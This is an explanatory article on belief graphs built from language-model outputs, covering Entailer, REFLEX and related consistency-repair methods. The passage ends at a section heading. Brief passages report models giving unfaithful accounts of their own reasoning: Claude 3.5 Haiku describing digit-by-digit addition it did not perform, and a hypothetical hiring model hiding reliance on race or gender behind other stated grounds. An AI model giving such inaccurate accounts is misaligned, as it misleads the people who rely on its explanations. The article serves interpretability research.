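# Belief graphs over language-model outputs: do the facts a model supports entail its answers?

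## What a belief graph is and what it claims

A belief graph is a network of statements that a language model labels as true, with links that record which statements follow from which. One of these statements is the model's answer to a question. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI built such graphs in the early 2020s. Language models had become good at answering questions, but nobody could tell whether or how an answer followed from the other statements a model would label as true.

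*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) introduces its graph-building system, REFLEX, by asking whether a giraffe or a spider gives live birth. Given each option separately, a language model answered yes to both "giraffes give live birth" and "spiders give live birth". It was more confident about spiders, so choosing its most confident answer would have meant choosing the spider.

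REFLEX then asks the model for reasons. The reasons for the giraffe are that mammals give live birth and that a giraffe is a mammal. The reasons for the spider are that rodents give live birth and that a spider is a rodent. Putting all these statements in one graph, with a link requiring that only one option be right, reveals a conflict that the separate questions had hidden. A program looks for the lowest-penalty change that removes the conflict. In this case it relabels the spider statement as false, which leaves the giraffe as the answer. Later models have long surpassed the one in this example, but the example still shows every part of a belief graph.

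Each sentence in the graph is a *statement*, something that can be true or false. A *hypothesis* is a candidate answer rewritten as a statement. For example, "Is the sky (A) blue (B) yellow" becomes "The sky is blue" and "The sky is yellow". *Premises* are statements offered together as reasons for a hypothesis. A *rule* links premises to the hypothesis they are supposed to entail, with a number for the model's confidence in the link. If the model answers yes when asked whether a statement is true, the statement is a *stated belief*.

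*Entailment* means that the premises, if true, make the hypothesis true. The premises need not be true. The spider rule is valid because spiders would give live birth if they were rodents and rodents gave live birth. In practice the standard is looser than in formal logic. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, count an entailment as valid if a person would typically infer the conclusion, and they concede that this is imprecise. Even the giraffe rule needs this looser standard. The platypus is a mammal and lays eggs, so "mammals give live birth" is false if it means all mammals. If it means most mammals, it does not guarantee that giraffes give live birth.

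Researchers usually build a belief graph by asking the model for reasons and then asking whether it accepts them. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, instead edited the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, to reverse its answer on one statement. They then drew an arrow from that statement to every other statement on which the answer also changed. These arrows record effects of the edit and may join statements that are logically unrelated.

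### Three claims in one picture

A reader could easily take the giraffe half of the REFLEX graph to show three things: that the model believes giraffes are mammals and mammals give live birth (the belief claim), that these statements entail the answer (the entailment claim), and that the model used them to reach the answer (the route claim). Each claim needs its own evidence.

Kassner and colleagues draw the arrows from premises to conclusion only for legibility, though this encourages the route claim. In the computation that repairs the graph, a rule constrains the statements at both ends of an arrow, and the arrow's direction has no effect. REFLEX also builds the graph in the opposite order, starting from a candidate answer and then prompting the model for statements that would support it.

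The belief and entailment claims can be true even when the route claim is false. Suppose a model answers "no" when asked whether kiwis can fly. Asked for reasons, it gives "kiwis are ratites" and "ratites cannot fly". It says yes to each when asked separately, and together they entail that kiwis cannot fly. But suppose the model answered "no" because the phrase "flightless kiwi" appeared many times in its training text, and nothing about ratites played any part. Then the belief claim is true, at least in the sense of stated belief, and so is the entailment claim, but the route claim is false. If someone edited the model so that it denied that kiwis are ratites, it would still answer "no" when asked whether kiwis can fly.

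*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Lindsey and colleagues traced the way Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. Some features inside the network performed addition, while others worked like a lookup table, with an entry for adding something near 36 to something near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. Those steps are correct and lead to 95, but as a description of what the network did, they leave out the lookup table.

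A belief graph can also contain a false premise and still accurately record how a model reached its answer. For example, a model might actually have chosen the spider because it represented spiders as rodents. A graph showing this would be more useful for finding out why the model makes mistakes than a chain of true statements supplied afterwards.

### What "faithful" means

Much of the confusion between these claims comes from the word "faithful", which papers on belief graphs use to describe their explanations. Its meaning varies between papers and sometimes within a single paper.

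Tafjord and colleagues built Entailer, which produces a chain of reasons for each candidate answer. They call a chain faithful if the answer follows from it. They call it truthful if it reflects the model's own beliefs, which they check by asking the model whether it accepts each premise and each step. These terms cover the entailment claim and the belief claim, but not the route claim.

Later in the same paper, Tafjord and colleagues use "faithful" in a different sense, to mean that the chain explains why the system picked its answer. Entailer guarantees this by picking the answer whose chain scores highest. They lost the guarantee when they let the model's direct confidence in an answer compete with the chains. For 16.8% of the questions in one test set and 14.2% in another, the chosen answer was not the one with the best chain. Even where the guarantee holds, it covers only the selection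 of the answer. The scores come from the language model, and the chain doesn't explain why the model gave one premise 0.99 and another 0.4.

Kassner and colleagues use the word in this system-level sense. REFLEX takes its final answer from the repaired graph rather than the language model's raw output, so the graph accurately represents how *the overall system* reached its prediction. They explicitly make no claim about the language model's internal reasoning.

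They also discuss explanations that are unfaithful to the model's own beliefs. In their example, the model accepts that heating ice will melt it, that melting ice will result in a puddle, and that these two statements entail that heating ice will leave a puddle, but it rejects the conclusion. The model's stated beliefs are therefore inconsistent, and this can be detected without knowing how the model produced them.

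Most other researchers use "faithful" in a stronger sense, which was in print before either system existed. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. A program trained on human-written explanations may learn to write plausible ones, but they aren't guaranteed to be faithful. The paper illustrates the harm of unfaithful explanations with a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model made the prediction.

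Barez and colleagues spell out what the stronger sense demands. They write about chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model produces before its answer, but their conditions carry over to a graph of premises:

- The steps must matter causally. If someone can replace a step with its negation and still get the same answer, the step was idle.
- The conclusion must depend on the reasoning. A series of logically correct steps can have nothing to do with what really led to the conclusion, as when a person has an ulterior motive.
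- The account must be complete enough to include every critical cause, though it need not describe every internal computation.
- The steps should be sound by the ordinary standards of good reasoning.

Barez and colleagues call all four conditions, including soundness, jointly necessary, but they also write that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can itself reason badly. For the route claim, soundness is surely not required, because an accurate account of a model's bad reasoning has to include the bad steps.

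In current usage, a faithful explanation is a true account of how the model produced its answer. The chains in Entailer and the graphs in REFLEX might be faithful in this sense, but their guarantees do not establish it. There is no settled test for faithfulness, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes as an open validation problem. Nobody can observe the whole decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect measures. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work by Parcalabescu and Frank in which different measures gave divergent results on the same data.

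### Why "belief", and in what sense

The Allen Institute researchers prefer "belief" to "knowledge" because a model's opinions may be wrong. For example, a model's statement that a spider gives live birth expresses a belief, but nobody would call it knowledge. Hase and colleagues add that philosophers have traditionally analysed knowledge as justified true belief, so it is harder to show that a model knows something than that it believes it.

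It is harder to say whether the term "belief" is justified. Tafjord and colleagues and Kassner and colleagues both take from Eric Schwitzgebel's *Belief* (2006), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the idea that an agent believes something if it acts as if that thing were true. They narrow "acts" to answering yes to a question.

This definition is much narrower than the encyclopedia entry's account. The entry lists assent among the dispositions that go with belief, along with surprise on learning that the claim is false, reliance on it when making plans, and willingness to accept whatever one is shown to follow from it. The model that accepted the melting and the puddle but refused the conclusion lacks that last disposition, at least about ice. The entry also leaves open whether belief consists in such dispositions or whether they are only outward signs of it. In Schwitzgebel's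 own theory, as *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes it, belief involves dispositions to think and to have conscious experiences as well as to behave. The graph builders took their formula from his survey of the field, not from the view he defends. They do call their definition simple, and they mention a stricter version in which the model must also say yes to paraphrases and implications.

Hase and colleagues start from Daniel Dennett, who argued that people attribute beliefs because doing so helps them predict behaviour. They quote his 1995 essay *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, where he defends talk of a raccoon's beliefs in a sense he calls "maximally bland (but maximally useful!)". *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives the fuller argument. To predict what something will do, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expect it to act accordingly.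 Dennett holds that anything is a believer if this strategy reliably predicts much of its behaviour, and that there is no further fact about whether it has beliefs.

This lends some support to the idea that language models have beliefs, but much less to drawing those beliefs as a network of sentences. Dennett warns that language pushes people to put convictions into exact words when those convictions had no exact form before. He compares this to a waiter asking a diner who has ordered baked beans how many they want. He thinks beliefs that resemble sentences stored in the head are a special case and may be a poor model for other beliefs. Asking a model a yes/no question about a sentence someone else wrote seems to impose exactness in a similar way.

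Dennett's criterion has the advantage of being testable. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, playing the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They asked for 16 different outputs per case, including probabilities, decisions and bets. Then they tested whether they could infer a single number per case from some of the outputs, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, and use it to predict the others. For highly capable models they could, and the predictions ranked cases correctly between 80% and 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models did much worse. This is decent evidence that "belief" is a useful word for what current models do, and suggests that it fitted the models of 2022 less well. But the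 study tested one uncertain fact at a time, so it does not show that a model's beliefs are related as premises and conclusions.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts Dennett's approach but finds it hard to apply because a language model's beliefs change easily with context. Models also readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role, so a "yes" may reflect the role rather than what the model believes.

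Some philosophers would rather look inside the model. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) want to find an *internal belief*, a mechanism by which the model tags a sentence as true or false and then uses that tag to work out its output. They accept that many theories of belief don't require such a mechanism. They want one for a practical reason, which is that a model's behaviour gave them little evidence, while researchers can read and alter every number in the network. Smolin and Wilder have since learned much more from behaviour, but that access is still a reason to look inside the model.

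The difference between stated and internal belief matters most for the route claim. On Dennett's account, or on the view that believing something is acting as if it were true, a model can count as believing every statement in a graph whatever goes on inside it, so neither account supports the idea that the statements produced the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein give the case of a language model that interviews job candidates and recommends whom to hire. It might rely on a candidate's race or gender while justifying the recommendation on different grounds. Those grounds could all be statements that the model affirms when asked, and could support the recommendation.

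## Building chains of reasons from a model's own answers

Entailer (Tafjord et al., 2022) produces reasons by *backward chaining*, or working backwards from an answer. A language model writes premises that would entail the answer, and the system then checks whether the same model classifies them as true. The system can repeat these steps for each premise. The model is T5-11B, a text-to-text network with 11 billion parameters. Tafjord and colleagues trained it further for this purpose and then froze it.

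### From a question to a proof

A separate model first turns each answer option into a hypothesis, so a question with four options gives four hypotheses. The main model then does three jobs, and a label in its input tells it which one to do:

- Given a hypothesis, it writes premises. For "a paperclip is made of metal", it wrote "a paperclip is made of steel" and "steel is a metal".
- Given a single statement, it outputs "true" or "false". The probability it gives to "true" is the statement's *direct score*. The first paperclip premise scored 0.995.
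- Given premises and a hypothesis, it judges whether the hypothesis would follow if the premises were true. This gives the *entailment score*, which was 0.998 for the paperclip step.

The first set of premises may be poor, so in its best configuration Entailer samples six sets for each answer. It discards any set in which a premise or the step itself scores below 0.5. It then gives each remaining set a *proof score* and keeps the highest:

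proof score = (product of the premise scores) × (entailment score)

Entailer then treats each premise as a new hypothesis and tries to prove it in the same way. A premise with a proof has two scores, and Entailer keeps the larger one. If the proof raises the premise's score, the score of every conclusion that depends on that premise rises too. If not, Entailer discards the proof and leaves the premise as an endpoint.

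Tafjord and colleagues illustrate the benefit with the question of whether a suit of armour conducts electricity. The model had low confidence in its direct answer, but high confidence that a suit of armour is made of metal and that metals conduct electricity. The paper doesn't give the scores, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the hypothesis has a direct score of 0.55, the premises score 0.98 and 0.97, and the entailment score is 0.95. The proof score is 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 0.90. This is higher than 0.55, so Entailer keeps the expansion.

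Splitting a hypothesis into premises doesn't always make it easier to judge. For example, the model was already very confident that Jupiter is the largest planet in the Solar System, and splitting that into a claim about the largest planet's mass and a claim about Jupiter's mass doesn't help. If the hypothesis were a premise, Entailer would keep its direct score. But Entailer requires at least one step of proof for an answer, so it always compares answers by their proof scores, even when the direct score is higher.

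### What the product measures

If the scores were accurate, independent probabilities, their product would be the probability that every premise is true and the step is valid. The hypothesis may be more probable than that, because it can be true for reasons the proof leaves out. Tafjord and colleagues recognise this, and in their algorithm a proof score of 0 means that there is no proof, not that the statement is false. Yet Entailer chooses the answer with the highest proof score, so a correct answer can be rejected because the model is bad at writing reasons for it. Long proofs are also at a disadvantage, since ten judgements at 0.97 each multiply to only 0.74.

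The scores are not accurate probabilities either. When Kassner and colleagues reused this model in REFLEX, they had to rescale its raw scores, which bunched near 0 and 1. Keeping the best of six samples also adds bias, because it favours proofs that the model overrates.

Later researchers have combined the scores differently. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation* (2024) builds a tree of statements logically related to a claim and uses all their scores together. If mistaken scores are sporadic, the rest of the tree can correct them.

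The simple product is still used, and has now been tested on much stronger models. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI agents, which carry out tasks by using tools over many steps. The method starts from the claim that the agent succeeded, splits it into smaller claims, has a model score each of the smallest ones against the record of what the agent did, and multiplies the scores.

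They also tested which part of the method helps. When they only told the model to reason by splitting up the claim, its confidence missed the actual success rate by 0.38 on average. When the model built the graph but then judged the main claim directly, the gap was 0.35. When it scored the smallest claims separately and a program multiplied the scores, the gap fell to 0.10. Nearly all the gain came from scoring the parts rather than from building the graph.

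This supports the idea behind the armour example, with two reservations. Models tend to be overconfident about agents' success, so some of the gain may come from multiplying numbers below 1, which always lowers the result. The method was also no better than the simple instruction at telling successes from failures, scoring 0.68 against 0.73 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. This second measure matters more for Entailer, which has to rank answers correctly.

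King and colleagues also require their smaller claims, taken together, to be equivalent to the main claim, which is a stricter requirement than Entailer's premises must meet. If one smaller claim is false, the main claim should be false too. The product of the smaller claims' probabilities can therefore estimate the probability of the main claim, provided the smaller claims are independent. King and colleagues checked this assumption and found that it holds only imperfectly.

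### Where the search stops

Many earlier systems for building proofs in ordinary language drew on supplied facts, and a chain was complete when it reached them. Entailer can accept outside facts, but Tafjord and colleagues gave it none in their tests. Its chains stop at statements the model is already confident about, or at a depth limit.

Suppose again, with invented numbers, that "metals conduct electricity" has a direct score of 0.97. Entailer finds two premises for it that score 0.99 and 0.98, with an entailment score of 0.99. The product is 0.96, below the direct score, so Entailer discards the proof and stops. If the false statement "copper is magnetic" also has a direct score of 0.97, and the other scores are the same, Entailer stops there too. The higher the model's direct score for a false statement, the less likely Entailer is to look further into the reasons for it.

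Entailer concluded that plants in a desert grow closer together, partly from the premise that a shortage of water makes plants crowd together to save it. The conclusion follows, but the premise is false. Kassner and colleagues describe a similar case in REFLEX, where the model assigned high confidence to the claims that a river delta is a reservoir and that a reservoir could always provide fresh water. The model had correctly answered that river deltas are not a permanent source of fresh water, but repairing the contradictions reversed that answer.

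The endpoints of a chain are still useful to a person who knows the subject. Tafjord and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical dialogue in which a user asks whether a magnet can attract a penny, and Entailer answers yes because pennies are made of copper and copper is magnetic. The user can see which premise is wrong and correct it, and Entailer would include the correction when it tries the question again.

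### What the model learned from

Much of the training data came from EntailmentBank, which Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021) describe in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*. It contains 1,840 school science questions, each with a tree of statements that leads from basic facts to the correct answer. Three trained graduate and undergraduate students wrote the trees, informally aiming to include everything a young child would need to know. One step, for example, combines "a mirror is a kind of reflective object" with a fact about light hitting reflective objects. Each tree took about 20 minutes, and a second annotator reviewed its steps. The trees contain 5,881 steps, an average of 3.2 per question.

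Every step in EntailmentBank is meant to be valid and every fact true, so a model trained on it alone would get no examples of bad reasoning. To get some, Tafjord and colleagues trained an early version of Entailer on the good examples and had it write proofs for wrong answers. For example, it wrote that a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. These proofs were useful for training, but a model that can produce a proof for any answer is a worry for the route claim.

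Crowdworkers then labelled 3,673 of these proofs, with at least three people labelling each one. They judged whether each premise was true and, separately, whether the conclusion would follow if the premises were true. This produced 7,013 labelled premises and 3,391 labelled steps, which were used as training data for the two scoring jobs.

Whether the premises are true and whether they entail the conclusion have to be judged separately, because either can fail alone. *BaRDa* (Clark, Dalvi Mishra and Tafjord, 2023), a test set that reuses some of these labels, shows this with variations on the suit of armour. "Armour is made of metal" and "metal conducts heat" are both true, but they do not entail that armour conducts electricity. That conclusion does follow from "armour is made of wood" and "wood conducts electricity", although both of these premises are false.

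The labels for the steps were noisy. Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, report that annotators of the Entailer data agreed 70% of the time, or 0.34 on a chance-corrected scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The instructions were loose, and Weir and colleagues found many redundant or fallacious arguments in this and a similar dataset, in which most steps were labeled "valid". An entailment score of 0.95 therefore means something like "people giving a quick verdict would probably accept this".

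Entailer's training also makes it harder to read its scores as the model's beliefs. The model learned to judge statements true or false from thousands of labelled examples, written in much the same style as the premises it generates. Its scores may therefore reflect that training as well as what T5 had already learned, and they are not evidence of what T5 would accept without this training.

### Accuracy with and without proofs

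Tafjord and colleagues tested whether choosing answers by proof would reduce Entailer's accuracy. They used questions it had not trained on, 500 from OpenBookQA and 557 from QuaRTz, which covers qualitative relationships. For comparison, they had the same model choose the option with the highest direct score.

| Method | OpenBookQA | QuaRTz |
|---|---|---|
| Direct score | 75.2% | 74.1% |
| Best proof (six samples, up to three steps deep) | 75.2% | 75.4% |

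Proofs did not significantly change Entailer's accuracy, and they were slow. A question with four options took about 360 seconds on one graphics processor with proofs up to three steps deep, and about 80 seconds with one-step proofs. The deeper proofs did not significantly improve accuracy, although Entailer used more than one level for 338 of the 500 OpenBookQA questions.

OpenBookQA should suit Entailer because most of its questions have a two-premise proof built in. Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues (2018), who introduced the dataset in *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*, gave crowdworkers a science fact, such as "metals conduct electricity", and asked them to think of a second, everyday fact and combine the two into a question with four options. In a sample of 100 questions, however, 21 did not need the science fact. Guessing would score 25%, and people score about 92%. If proofs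 gave no overall advantage on this dataset, they would probably give none on questions that simply ask for a fact.

The two methods were equally accurate but often gave different answers. On 51 of the OpenBookQA questions, Entailer was wrong and the direct answer was right. Since the totals were equal, the reverse must have happened on about 51 others, so using proofs changed whether the answer was right on roughly a fifth of the questions. The proofs therefore do affect the system's answers. The disagreement also shows that the direct answer often came from something other than the best proof, since otherwise the two methods would agree.

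When Entailer let direct confidence compete with the proofs, it could no longer guarantee that the chosen answer had the best proof, and its accuracy did not improve significantly.

### Whether people find the proofs convincing

To judge the quality of the proofs, Tafjord and colleagues compared them with free-form explanations from Macaw, an earlier question-answering system. Six annotators from their institute rated 100 pairs. They saw the explanations in scrambled order and did not know that two systems had written them.

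The annotators judged that the conclusion clearly followed from the premises in over 70% of Entailer's proofs, compared with 34% of Macaw's explanations. They preferred Entailer's explanation in 57% of pairs and Macaw's in 23%. They rated about 90% of Entailer's premises as correct and were unsure about nearly all the rest.

For example, when asked why a penny could serve as an electrical conductor, Macaw answered only that "metal is an electrical conductor", which didn't mention the penny. Entailer's premises were that a penny is made of copper and that copper conducts electricity. In another case, Macaw stated one sentence twice.

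But every pair explained a correct answer. We can therefore infer little from the low rate of false premises about the proofs users would see when Entailer is wrong, which is when they most need to spot a bad one. We also can't tell from the comparison how much the checking contributed, because Macaw differs from Entailer in other ways. Tafjord and colleagues chose not to test Entailer's own premise-writer without the checks because they reasoned that it would necessarily do worse. It would certainly do worse by the model's own scores, but a test would have been useful for measuring how much worse people found it.

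Even a proof of a correct answer can rest on an argument that would also support a wrong one. In one example, the question was what plants are the source of, and the options were turkeys, tomatoes, cows and chickens. Entailer chose tomatoes, because plants are the source of food and tomatoes are a kind of food. Turkeys are also a kind of food, so the same argument would support choosing them. A reader who already knows that the answer is tomatoes could easily miss this.

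Tafjord and colleagues take the ratings as a sign that these trees are trustworthy explanations of the system's behaviour. However, the annotators saw only the text, so they could judge whether an argument was convincing but not whether it described how the model worked. Their ratings support the entailment claim for correct answers but are not evidence for or against the route claim.

### How the proofs go wrong

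Tafjord and colleagues sorted the 51 questions that Entailer got wrong and the direct method got right. They blamed false beliefs for 33% of the errors, like the one about desert plants. Another 20% came from the questions themselves, which were ambiguous or had more than one good answer. The remaining 47% were errors of reasoning, of four kinds:

- **Near-tautologies (20%).** One premise nearly repeats the hypothesis.
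- **Basic errors (10%).** The conclusion does not follow. New leaves grow in the fall, according to one proof, because old leaves fall then and new leaves begin to grow.
- **Reasoning backwards from a purpose (9%).** Cooking requires a fire because cooking requires heat and fire can provide heat. Other things can provide heat as well.
- **Exceptions (8%).** Seeds are often found inside fruits and a strawberry is a fruit, so seeds are often found inside a strawberry. They are on the outside.

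Near-tautologies are the most interesting because the scoring rule favors them. If a premise paraphrases the hypothesis, the step is trivially valid, so its entailment score should be close to 1. The proof score is then close to the model's direct score for the paraphrase. Suppose the model gives a false hypothesis 0.55 and a reworded version 0.75. Entailer can "prove" the hypothesis with a score of nearly 0.75 without adding any reason to believe it, and six samples give it several chances to find a higher-scoring rewording.

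Proofs of correct answers can also restate the claim they are meant to support. Entailer supported "an animal can hunt by cracking open a shell" with "an animal can catch prey by cracking open a shell", plus the premise that catching prey is hunting it. Annotators answered a separate question about whether an explanation added anything new, so a proof like this could still get full marks for its logic. Dalvi and colleagues had earlier trained a model to write whole trees from only a question and its answer. In a sample of these trees, about 35% were valid and informative, and about a quarter of the rest were valid but largely repeated the question and answer.

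### One question at a time

Entailer starts over with each question. In *From Models to Microtheories*, Weir, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2024) object that such belief graphs reveal only disconnected parts of what a model knows, so they tried to extract its view of a whole topic. They had GPT-4 write facts that would support the answers to several hundred school science questions, removed duplicates, and looked for the smallest set that would still entail the answers. They needed 800 facts to cover 744 questions. With more facts than questions, the set looks more like a long list than a compact theory, although a few dozen of the facts each served more than ten questions.

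Entailer builds its proofs separately and never compares them, even within a single question. Tafjord and colleagues assume that the model is generally consistent, but admit that it sometimes accepts contradictory statements. Entailer could therefore use "copper is magnetic" to support one answer and "copper is not magnetic" to support another.

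## Joining the chains into one graph and removing its contradictions

A program can find the contradiction between "copper is magnetic" and "copper is not magnetic" only if both statements are in the same graph. It then has to decide which one to give up. Systems built between 2021 and 2023 used a *weighted MaxSAT* solver to decide, which assigns true or false to every statement so as to minimize the total weight of the violated constraints. The systems differ mainly in where the constraints come from, and that seems to affect how much the repair improves the answers.

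### Constraints written by hand

In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) put yes/no questions about 85 animals and plants to Macaw, the question-answering model later compared with Entailer. They stored the answers in a memory and supplied 2,612 constraints themselves, drawn mostly from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts. Some constraints were implications, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". Others ruled out belonging to two categories at once, such as bird and fish.

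The method treats Macaw's answers as constraints too. If Macaw labels "a poodle is a dog" true with confidence 0.9, labeling it false adds a penalty of 0.9. If the implication about tails has a weight of 0.8, labeling a poodle as a dog without a tail adds 0.8. The solver looks for the set of labels with the lowest total penalty. For example, Macaw labeled both "a pine is a plant" and "a pine is a vertebrate" true. Labeling the first false would have broken further constraints, because Macaw also labeled "a pine is a tree" true, so the solver labeled the second false.

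Macaw accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. For example, it accepted that a poodle is a bathroom. The solver raised Macaw's F1, a score that combines those two percentages, from 69.3 to 85.8, and its consistency from 72.5% to about 95%. Kassner and colleagues also tried putting earlier answers into the prompt. Macaw wrongly answered that swallows have gills, but answered correctly when the prompt included its earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish. Using both methods together raised F1 to 86.6.

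These gains should be discounted somewhat. The constraints contain facts that Macaw may have lacked, so some of the improvement is due to the people who chose them. The answer key also depends on the constraints, because annotators labelled only the statements at the start of each chain of implications and a program inferred the other labels from the constraints. Any method that enforces the same constraints will therefore tend to move answers towards that key.

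The solver can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats catch mice and have tails. Several constraints treated such facts as weak evidence of being a cat, and together they outweighed the strong constraint against it. These weak constraints run backwards, from having a tail to being a dog, a cat or some other tailed animal. They were included to discourage the solver from labelling everything false, which would satisfy every implication because an implication is broken only when its condition is true and its conclusion is false.

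### Reasons for "true" and for "false"

*Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) removes the need for handwritten constraints by having GPT-3 write the statements. The name refers to Socrates's practice of drawing out what people believe and discarding whatever leads to contradiction. Given the claim "war cannot have a tie", the system prompts GPT-3 to continue from "True, because" and separately from "False, because". For "true", GPT-3 wrote that a war always has a victor and a loser. The system then treats each explanation as a new claim and asks for reasons for and against it. Because a model will argue for either answer, its explanations may be unreliable, a problem discussed in a later section.

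Explanations produced this way are unreliable, so Jung and colleagues prompt GPT-3 with each explanation and its negation, and trust the explanation only if the two get opposite answers. GPT-3 labeled both "one is a number that comes before zero" and "one is a number that comes after zero" true, so these statements fail the test. A branch of the tree stops growing once it reaches a statement that passes. If a branch reaches the depth limit of two without one, the system removes the branch.

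The same two questions give each statement a *belief weight*:

belief weight = (p − q) / (p + q)

Here p is the probability the model gives to "true" for the statement, and q is the probability it gives to "true" for the negation. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, the weight is 0.8. If p stays at 0.9 but q is 0.4, the weight falls to 0.38. Entailer's direct score would be 0.9 in both cases, because it does not depend on q.

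Jung and colleagues first derived the links between statements from GPT-3, by measuring how much more likely it was to write a given explanation after one answer than after the other. They got better results from a separate *inference model*, a smaller network trained to judge whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, with every link given a weight of 1. On the development questions of Com2Sense, a common-sense test where guessing scores 50%, asking GPT-3 directly scored 58.1%. The full method scored 65.6% with GPT-3's links and 72.5% with the inference model's. The comparison is not quite fair to GPT-3, because GPT-3's links joined each claim only to its own explanations, while the inference model could compare any two statements in the tree.

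Nearly half of the gain therefore came with the outside model, and the links in the best version record that model's judgements, not GPT-3's. True premises did not guarantee a correct answer. Six specialists rated the statements the solver had kept as true for 50 wrongly answered questions from another dataset. For 42% of those questions, all the statements were factual. Many of the questions had no clear-cut answer, so the premises could reasonably support the answer the dataset counted as wrong.

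### Links between answers

Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, also took links from a separate inference model but did not ask for reasons. Their system, ConCoRD, collects candidate answers to each question in a batch and looks for conflicts between them. In their example, a model's top answer is Tbilisi for the capitals of both Georgia and Afghanistan. The inference model marks the two answers as contradictory, and the solver changes the answer for Afghanistan to the model's second choice, Kabul.

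One setting, β, controls how much weight the solver gives each model. At β = 1 it keeps the original answers, and at β = 0 it selects answers only for their compatibility according to the inference model. Mitchell and colleagues tuned β separately for each task and found it the more important of their two main settings.

On the BeliefBank questions, ConCoRD raised the F1 of the smaller of two Macaw models from 83.1 to 91.4. Replacing the links it detected with the handwritten constraints raised F1 only to 86.2, even though the answers then obeyed those constraints slightly more often (93.4%, against 92.0% with the detected links).

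Mitchell and colleagues also noticed that the solver is more likely to wrongly label a statement false when it has many consequences. Suppose "a sparrow is a bird" entails ten other statements, and Macaw wrongly labels two of them false. The solver may incur a smaller penalty by labelling "a sparrow is a bird" false too, although the other eight consequences agree with it. They reduced this problem, and improved results throughout, by favouring labels that make a statement and its consequence both true over labels that only avoid violating the entailment.

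### How REFLEX grows its graph

Links between single statements cannot express most arguments. "Mammals give live birth" says nothing about giraffes until "a giraffe is a mammal" joins it. REFLEX uses rules with several premises, which it gets from Entailer along with the statements and their scores. It builds one graph for the whole question:

1. It turns each answer option into a hypothesis and starts from these at depth 0.
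2. It asks Entailer whether the statement is true, and adds the statement to the graph with that label and a confidence.
3. A small separate model writes the statement's negation. REFLEX joins the two with an *exclusive-or* constraint, which carries a penalty unless exactly one of them is true. It then treats the negation as a statement in its own right, one level deeper.
4. Above the depth limit of five, Entailer writes premises for the statement and scores the rule that connects them to it. REFLEX repeats the process for each premise, one level deeper.
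5. Once every hypothesis has its part of the graph, REFLEX adds the *multiple-choice constraint*. At least one hypothesis must be true, and every pair of hypotheses that are both true incurs a penalty. It is only a penalty because some questions have more than one acceptable answer.

Because negations get premises too, the graph contains reasons for and against each answer. Kassner and colleagues give its average size as over 350 nodes per question in one place and about 600 in another, whereas a maieutic tree has at most 18 explanations. Each call to Entailer takes about two seconds, so building a graph takes around ten seconds with as many calls as possible in parallel, or several minutes one at a time. The solver then takes less than a millisecond.

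### Choosing what to give up

Every label in the graph has a cost for flipping it, and every rule has a cost for breaking it. The solver finds the labels with the lowest total:

total cost = costs of all flipped labels + costs of all broken rules

A rule with premises A and B and conclusion C is broken only when A and B are true and C is false. The rule is therefore satisfied whenever A is false, B is false, or C is true, so the solver can remove a conflict by changing either a premise or the conclusion.

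The melting-ice example, in which Entailer accepted both premises and the rule but denied the conclusion, shows how this works. With invented costs, the solver has these ways out:

| Change | Cost if the denial is weak | Cost if the denial is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Deny that heating ice melts it | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Deny that melting ice results in a puddle | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Break the rule | 0.7 | 0.7 |
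| Accept that heating ice leaves a puddle | 0.3 | 0.95 |

If the model labels the conclusion false with low confidence, the solver changes that label to true, which has the smallest penalty, 0.3. If the confidence is high, changing the label would carry a penalty of 0.95, so the solver violates the rule instead, at a penalty of 0.7. REFLEX then deletes the violated rule from the final graph. This removes the contradiction from the graph but leaves both premises labeled true and the conclusion labeled false, and the graph no longer shows the inference that revealed the conflict.

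Other parts of the graph can change the outcome. In the actual example, Entailer labeled both "heating ice will leave a puddle" and its negated copy, "heating ice will not leave a puddle", as false. Suppose the penalty is 0.6 for flipping the copy and 1.1 for breaking the exclusive-or constraint. With the strong denial, the solver could keep the conclusion false by breaking the rule and flipping the copy, for a total penalty of 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3. Marking the conclusion true satisfies both constraints for a penalty of only 0.95, so the solver now does that. REFLEX reached the correct answer this way, because the rule and the exclusive-or constraint both favored making the conclusion true.

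REFLEX treats the probability of each possible set of labels as proportional to e to the power of minus its total penalty, so the set with the lowest total penalty is the most probable. This holds only under the penalties REFLEX assigns, which depend on more than the model's confidence.

### Where the costs come from

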